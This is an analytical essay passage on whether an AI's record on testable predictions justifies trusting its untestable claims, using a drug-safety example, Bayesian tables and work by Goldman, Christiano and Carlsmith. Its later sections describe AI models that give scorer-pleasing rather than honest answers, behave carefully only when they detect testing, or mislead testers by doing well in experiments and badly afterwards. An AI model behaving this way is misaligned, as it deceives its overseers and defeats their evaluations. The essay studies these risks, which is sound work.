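Scientists can extend trust in microscopes step by step. Magnus borrows an example from the philosopher Ian Hacking, in which manufacturers shrink a metal grid photographically. A biologist could look at a series of these grids, from one visible to the naked eye to one too small to see unaided, and check that the microscope shows the same pattern each time. Scientists can then check an electron microscope against an optical one, using objects that both can show.

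The company could try something similar by testing the AI's predictions for three days, three months and three years. If accuracy doesn't fall, that is a reason to trust the AI a little beyond the range tested. But each further step adds some doubt. If the AI has a 95% chance of staying reliable at each step, it has about a 60% chance of staying reliable through ten.

The telescope showed buildings accurately, but it could still mislead observers about objects in the sky. Galileo saw Saturn as a large body with a smaller one on each side. In the 1650s Christiaan Huygens, who had a better telescope, worked out that the planet has a ring.

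A telescope bends light in the same way whether or not anyone can check the image, but a network can process two questions very differently, and the wording often makes it obvious which answer people can check. An AI therefore does not necessarily pass Magnus's test just because the same network answers questions about three days and thirty years. Hinsen (2023), in *Establishing trust in automated reasoning*, points out that a slightly faulty microscope may give a distorted image that an experienced user will recognise, whereas a small fault in software can cause errors of any kind and size.

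### Trusting experts without following their reasoning

Patients take medicines for decades on the advice of doctors whose reasoning they can't follow. One defence of such trust is reliabilism, a theory that the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. It holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain how the process works. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) mentions this view in connection with AI. Under reliabilism, a system can give justified answers without understanding anything, as long as its answers are reliably true.

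Hinsen discusses a version for software, computational reliabilism, in which a procedure is trusted because it has given mostly good results in many uses. He adds that in practice only mature software with many users can accumulate enough checked results. An AI system that its developers replace every few months may never accumulate enough.

Reliabilism supports the use of spot-checks, but it doesn't establish step 3. The company could describe the process as "this AI's answers about compounds", which has passed 100 tests, or as "this AI's answers about effects decades away", which has passed none. Philosophers call the problem of choosing between such descriptions the generality problem, and it is much the same as the problem of choosing a reference class.

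In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. Scientists judge each other partly by comparing a colleague's opinions with their own, which a novice can't do. Scientists who can't follow an AI's reasoning are in much the same position as novices, however much they know about their field.

Goldman compares the novice to a juror who has to choose between two eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. The AI's 100 passed tests are like the eyesight test. The company also needs to find out whether the AI had information from which it could work out the answer, which is like checking that the witness was there. Decades of medical records from people who took similar compounds would count as such information. If the training data covered only three-day experiments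 on cells, the AI lacked that information, and its good record doesn't make up for the gap.

According to Goldman, a novice can use five kinds of evidence to judge experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, the opinions of people qualified to assess them, their interests and biases, and their track records. Most of these are weaker for an AI. Nobody can follow its arguments, and other AI systems may agree with it because they learned from the same data. Its biases depend on its training, which outsiders rarely know in detail. People qualified to assess it will probably rely on its track record.

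A good record in one subject is a poor guide to accuracy in another, even for the best scientists. Galileo was right about Jupiter's moons but wrong about the tides, which he attributed to the Earth's motion, dismissing the idea that the Moon causes them.

### Why the record might not carry over

Whatever makes a claim untestable often also makes it harder to get right. A drug's effects over thirty years depend on ageing, other illnesses and other drugs, which matter little in a three-day test on cells in a dish. Two of the scientists Morris interviewed, a hydrologist and a climate scientist, similarly questioned whether models in their own fields, trained on past data, would predict well in a changing climate.

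Training can widen the gap. Developers can reward an AI for being correct only where someone knows the correct answer. For other questions, they can reward answers that people find convincing, or give no reward at all. Training can therefore make predictions fail exactly where people become unable to test them, a pattern that nothing in nature produces.

Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, argues that some reasons for accepting a human scientist's explanations don't apply to an AI's. Scientists lose credibility when they give unreliable explanations, their colleagues can exclude them for misconduct, and anyone can ask them follow-up questions. An AI agent has no career or reputation to lose, and its replies to questions may not reflect how it reached its answer.

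This is a real difference, but it matters less for untestable claims than for others. A toxicologist who says that a compound is safe for thirty years may have retired before anyone finds out, so the fear of being proved wrong is a weak incentive. Reputation probably helps mainly because scientists caught being careless about one claim lose people's trust in all their others, which encourages careful habits. An AI's developers have a reputation too, and can retrain or withdraw the system, but they can respond only to errors that someone discovers. Mo suggests lighter oversight for agents in areas where people have checked them extensively and heavier oversight for new uses, which is incompatible with step 3.

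The company could ask the AI how reliable it is about effects thirty years away, but the answer would be another claim that nobody can test. Even if the AI's three-day predictions made with 90% confidence come true 90% of the time, the company would still have to assume that its thirty-year predictions are as well calibrated.

Magnus quotes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who makes a similar point about microscopes. We can compare a tree's reflection in water with the tree itself, but when we look at a microbe through a microscope, we have only the image and assume that it resembles the microbe. Van Fraassen thinks it is reasonable to believe in microbes, but also reasonable to withhold belief. That seems too cautious about microbes, because the overlapping checks on microscopes are so good, but few untestable claims from an AI have anything like that support.

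### Three predictors with the same record

The AI in the example could be any of these:

- A fully reliable predictor, which is right about everything.
- A tested-only predictor, which is right about everything people can test but only guesses about the rest. It is right about half of the yes-or-no claims that nobody can test.
- A 90% predictor, which is right 90% of the time whether or not people can test the claim.

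The 90% predictor would pass 100 tests in a row with probability 0.9 to the power of 100, or about one in 37,600. The fully reliable predictor would certainly pass them all, so the record divides the odds of the 90% predictor against the fully reliable one by about 37,600. But the tested-only predictor would certainly pass them all too, so the record doesn't change the odds between it and the fully reliable predictor, and neither would another million tests of the same kind.

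Suppose the company starts by giving the fully reliable predictor a 30% chance, the tested-only predictor 10% and the 90% predictor 60%:

| Tests passed in a row | Fully reliable | Tested-only | 90% predictor | Next testable claim is right | Untestable claim is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10% | 60% | 94% | 89.0% |
| 20 | 63% | 21% | 15% | 98% | 87.9% |
| 100 | 75% | 25% | 0.004% | nearly 100% | 87.5% |

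The perfect record makes the company almost certain about the next testable claim but slightly less confident about the untestable one. The drop in confidence is justified because the AI was at first most likely a 90% predictor, which would usually be right about the thirty years. The tests have ruled that out, and there is now a 25% chance that the AI is only guessing about them.

The record would have helped more if the company had started with serious doubts about the AI's competence. Suppose the company had given a 50% chance that the AI was guessing about everything, and halved the other three figures. The record would then have raised the company's confidence in the untestable claim from about 70% to 87.5%.

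The company ends up at 87.5% in both cases. Let a be the starting probability of the fully reliable predictor, b that of the tested-only predictor, and r the share of untestable claims that the tested-only predictor gets right. With enough passed tests, confidence in an untestable claim settles at

(a + b × r) / (a + b)

If the company had initially thought the fully reliable predictor 100 times as likely as the tested-only one, it would end up more than 99% confident that the AI was fully reliable. How far to trust the AI beyond the tests therefore depends on how plausible a tested-only predictor was before the tests.

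### Inaccessible information

An AI could be accurate only on claims that can be tested if it relies on a shortcut that gives the right answers from a wrong mechanism. For example, it might use a pattern in cells that helps it predict the next three days but is no help in predicting the next thirty years. The AI might also have the information it needs to answer correctly but give a different answer.

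In *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano (2020) imagines a model that predicts what Alice will say. Its developers can train it by comparing its predictions with what she says. To predict well, the model may have to represent what she is thinking, but nobody can check that directly, so it is hard to train the model to report it. Christiano calls such information inaccessible.

Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that gives checkable answers would also give this information. For example, a model that predicts tomorrow by accurately simulating physics might predict next year by running the simulation for longer. He isn't sure whether long-term predictions are accessible in this way. He is more doubtful that a model of a person's behaviour would also describe their thoughts in words people can understand, because the model would need extra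 mechanisms to do that.

In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Flint imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newton's mechanics, where people train a model on the positions of the planets over a few hundred days. The model might come to use something equivalent to the planets' masses while outputting only their positions. People could train it to state the masses too, but without another way to measure mass, they couldn't tell whether its answers were right. Correct positions wouldn't show that the masses were correct, since Le Verrier predicted Neptune's position well and its mass badly.

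#### Honest answers and pleasing answers

Developers could train an AI on both kinds of question by rewarding correct answers where they can check and plausible, consistent answers where they can't. Christiano points out that an AI could do well in this training either by reporting what its own information implies or by giving whatever answer the people scoring it will like best. Both methods produce the same answers when the scorers know the truth, but when they don't, the second produces answers that sound right to them.

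Training can even favour answers that please the scorers over true ones. If people score 1,000 answers and are mistaken about 10 of the questions, an honest AI that knows all the answers loses 10 points, while an AI that perfectly predicts the scorers' opinions loses none.

Christiano sees some hope in the fact that honest answers could take less computation than pleasing ones, because an AI that gives pleasing answers may have to work out both the truth and what to say. He doesn't know how to use this. In 2021 he and his colleagues named the wider problem "eliciting latent knowledge", meaning getting a model to report what it has learned. Researchers have not found a general solution.

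An AI might also be careful only with answers it expects people to check. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that leading language models can often detect when someone is testing them.

How plausible this is depends on the system. Nobody rewarded AlphaFold for sounding convincing, so it has had little opportunity to learn to please people. A language model trained partly on human ratings has had much more opportunity to do so.

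### Telling a reliable predictor from a tested-only one

The laboratory can't tell these two predictors apart by testing them under new conditions, as it could with a shortcut, because nobody can run the decisive test. There are at least five other sources of evidence, all imperfect.

#### Choosing tests after the AI has made its claims

If the AI is careful only about claims it expects people to check, the laboratory can have it seal all its claims before choosing which ones to test. This works best when the AI can't tell which claims the laboratory is able to test, for example because the laboratory uses a measuring technique that nobody had described when the AI's training ended. But an AI that knows some biology can easily work out that nobody will check a claim about what happens over thirty years this year.

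#### Waiting until the claims become testable

Goldman gives the example of a prediction that a solar eclipse will occur in Santa Fe in 2130. Today only people with some knowledge of astronomy can judge it, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it by looking up.

A new method can also make a claim testable. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people could never find out what the stars are made of. About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen identified elements in the Sun from dark lines in the spectrum of its light.

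Delayed tests are valuable because the tested-only predictor often fails them. In the example, it guesses right half the time, so each success doubles the odds in favour of the fully reliable predictor. Ten successes in a row raise those odds from 3:1 to about 3,000:1. But if the tested-only predictor has learned to make claims that sound right, and 80% of such claims are true, ten successes raise the odds only to about 28:1.

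The obvious problem is that the results will arrive after the company has sold the drug and the developers have replaced the AI. Developers could instead withhold later data, as in the cyclone experiment, by training an AI only on data from before 1996 and asking it about drugs that people have now taken for thirty years. If they can prevent leakage, this is probably the most useful test for the company, but it doesn't help with claims that will never be testable.

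#### Finding out how the developers trained the AI

The company can ask which answers the developers rewarded and how they judged correctness. If they rewarded long-term safety claims because toxicologists found them convincing, the AI may have learned what toxicologists believe. If they checked the claims against the health records of people who had taken the drugs for decades, the AI's claims deserve more trust.

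Training records can show that a problem is likely, but not that it is absent. Two networks trained on the same data can make the same predictions for every case in that data and still differ on cases outside it.

#### Studying the network's internals

Researchers can look for a pattern of activity inside the network that appears when a statement is true but not when it is false. They could then check whether the pattern appears when the AI predicts that the compound will be safe for thirty years.

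To find such a pattern, they need statements whose truth they already know. For most of these, what is true is also what people believe, so the pattern they find may track belief rather than truth. They can try to separate the two by using questions on which most experts were wrong until an experiment corrected them. Few such questions exist, and the AI may have read about the corrections.

#### Comparing independent systems

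Hinsen counts agreement between different approaches as a source of reliability. He also warns that if a whole field uses the same software, nobody is left to criticise it.

Suppose several AI systems are each right about 80% of yes-or-no claims like the one about the compound. If their errors are independent, two systems that agree are right 94% of the time. Now suppose they all make the same mistake on 10% of claims, because they learned it from the same papers, and each errs independently on one in nine of the rest. Each is still right 80% of the time, but two that agree are right only about 86% of the time.

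Adding many more systems makes unanimous agreement less reliable. If 20 systems all agree, they are right only 46% of the time, because systems with independent errors will rarely all be right about the same claim, while a shared mistake makes them unanimous every time. Real systems also agree on easy claims, so unanimity is usually a better sign than this. But the company should look for systems with different data and training before it takes their agreement as support.

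### Carlsmith on judging AI research

The same problem comes up in plans to have AI systems do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) thinks research done this way could be essential if AI progress becomes very fast, and he asks how people would know whether it was any good.

People can evaluate the research itself or the process that produced it. A reader of a physics textbook, for example, can work through its claims or consider the authors' reputations and the peer review. Most judgements combine the two. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed alibi partly because the suspect doesn't seem capable of inventing it. The same alibi would be much less convincing from a superintelligent AI, which might be able to invent it.

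Carlsmith divides research according to how people judge it:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | How well that has worked |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a number, such as a model's error in predicting text | See whether the number improved | Very well |
| Normal science, including mathematics | Experiments, new predictions and mathematical checks | Well, with much agreement among experts |
| Conceptual research, such as philosophy and long-range forecasting | Think about it and argue | Poorly, with lasting disagreement |

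Whether an idea counts as normal science here depends on how people can check it, so Einstein's theory of relativity counts, even though it was a great conceptual advance.

Some alignment research involves improving a score. Anthropic, for example, studied ten ways language models misbehave, such as giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and used a metric to score the research. A better score is evidence of progress on the behaviour the metric measures, but it isn't evidence about whether those ten behaviours will matter most in more powerful systems.

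#### Using easy cases to learn about hard ones

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about having AI systems do the experimental part of alignment research, because people can check the results. He suggests that these systems could then help find ways to judge the conceptual part. Several of his proposals are attempts to get evidence for something like step 3:

- Train an AI on easy physics problems, see how it does on harder ones that people can still check, and use the result to estimate how it will do on problems that they can't.
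- Keep recent results in string theory out of the training data, and see whether physicists from other fields can reach them with the AI's help.
- Plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, and see whether AI assistance helps people who had missed them.

These experiments are better evidence than a long record on easy problems, because they measure how the AI performs on problems its users cannot judge. But someone has to know the answers to score the experiments, so it is still an assumption that the results extend to questions nobody can answer. Carlsmith also accepts that an AI that deliberately misled its testers could defeat this approach by doing well in the experiments and badly afterwards.

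Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are more pessimistic, even about AI agents that aren't trying to sabotage anything. Many tasks in alignment research have no clear criteria, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the agents' work would therefore contain undetected errors, and could lead to safety assessments that are convincing but disastrously wrong.

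### Value judgements

A good record of scientific predictions is least useful for deciding whether to trust an AI's claims about what people ought to do. Suppose the AI predicts that a drug will prevent 100 strokes and cause 20 serious bleeds for every 10,000 patients, and recommends that doctors prescribe it. A clinical trial can test both numbers. But if these are the only outcomes that matter, the recommendation is right only if a bleed is less than five times as bad as a stroke. Someone who accepts both predictions but thinks a bleed is six times as bad should reject the drug.

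No trial can settle how bad a bleed is compared with a stroke. Doctors can measure how long each kind of patient spends in hospital, or ask patients which they would rather avoid, but someone still has to decide how much each of those things should count. The claim about thirty years will become testable in thirty years, but this comparison never will, and people disagree about whether it has a correct answer at all.

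This also makes the problem of pleasing answers harder. When developers train an AI on value judgements, the only feedback they can give is people's opinions. They can't include questions with measured answers to check whether the AI is reporting its best judgement or repeating the opinions of whoever scored it.

A good scientific record is still somewhat relevant to moral and political disputes, because many of them are partly about facts. An AI could also build up a record in a narrower skill, such as finding mistakes in arguments. Carlsmith notes that philosophers often agree about which work is good even when they disagree about the conclusions. Such a record would be a reason to read the AI's argument about the drug carefully, but not a reason to accept a conclusion if nobody can follow the argument for it.

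Once the AI's record on similar predictions is good enough, doctors can use the two numbers it predicts for the drug's effects on strokes and bleeds. Each patient can then decide how bad a bleed is compared with a stroke.
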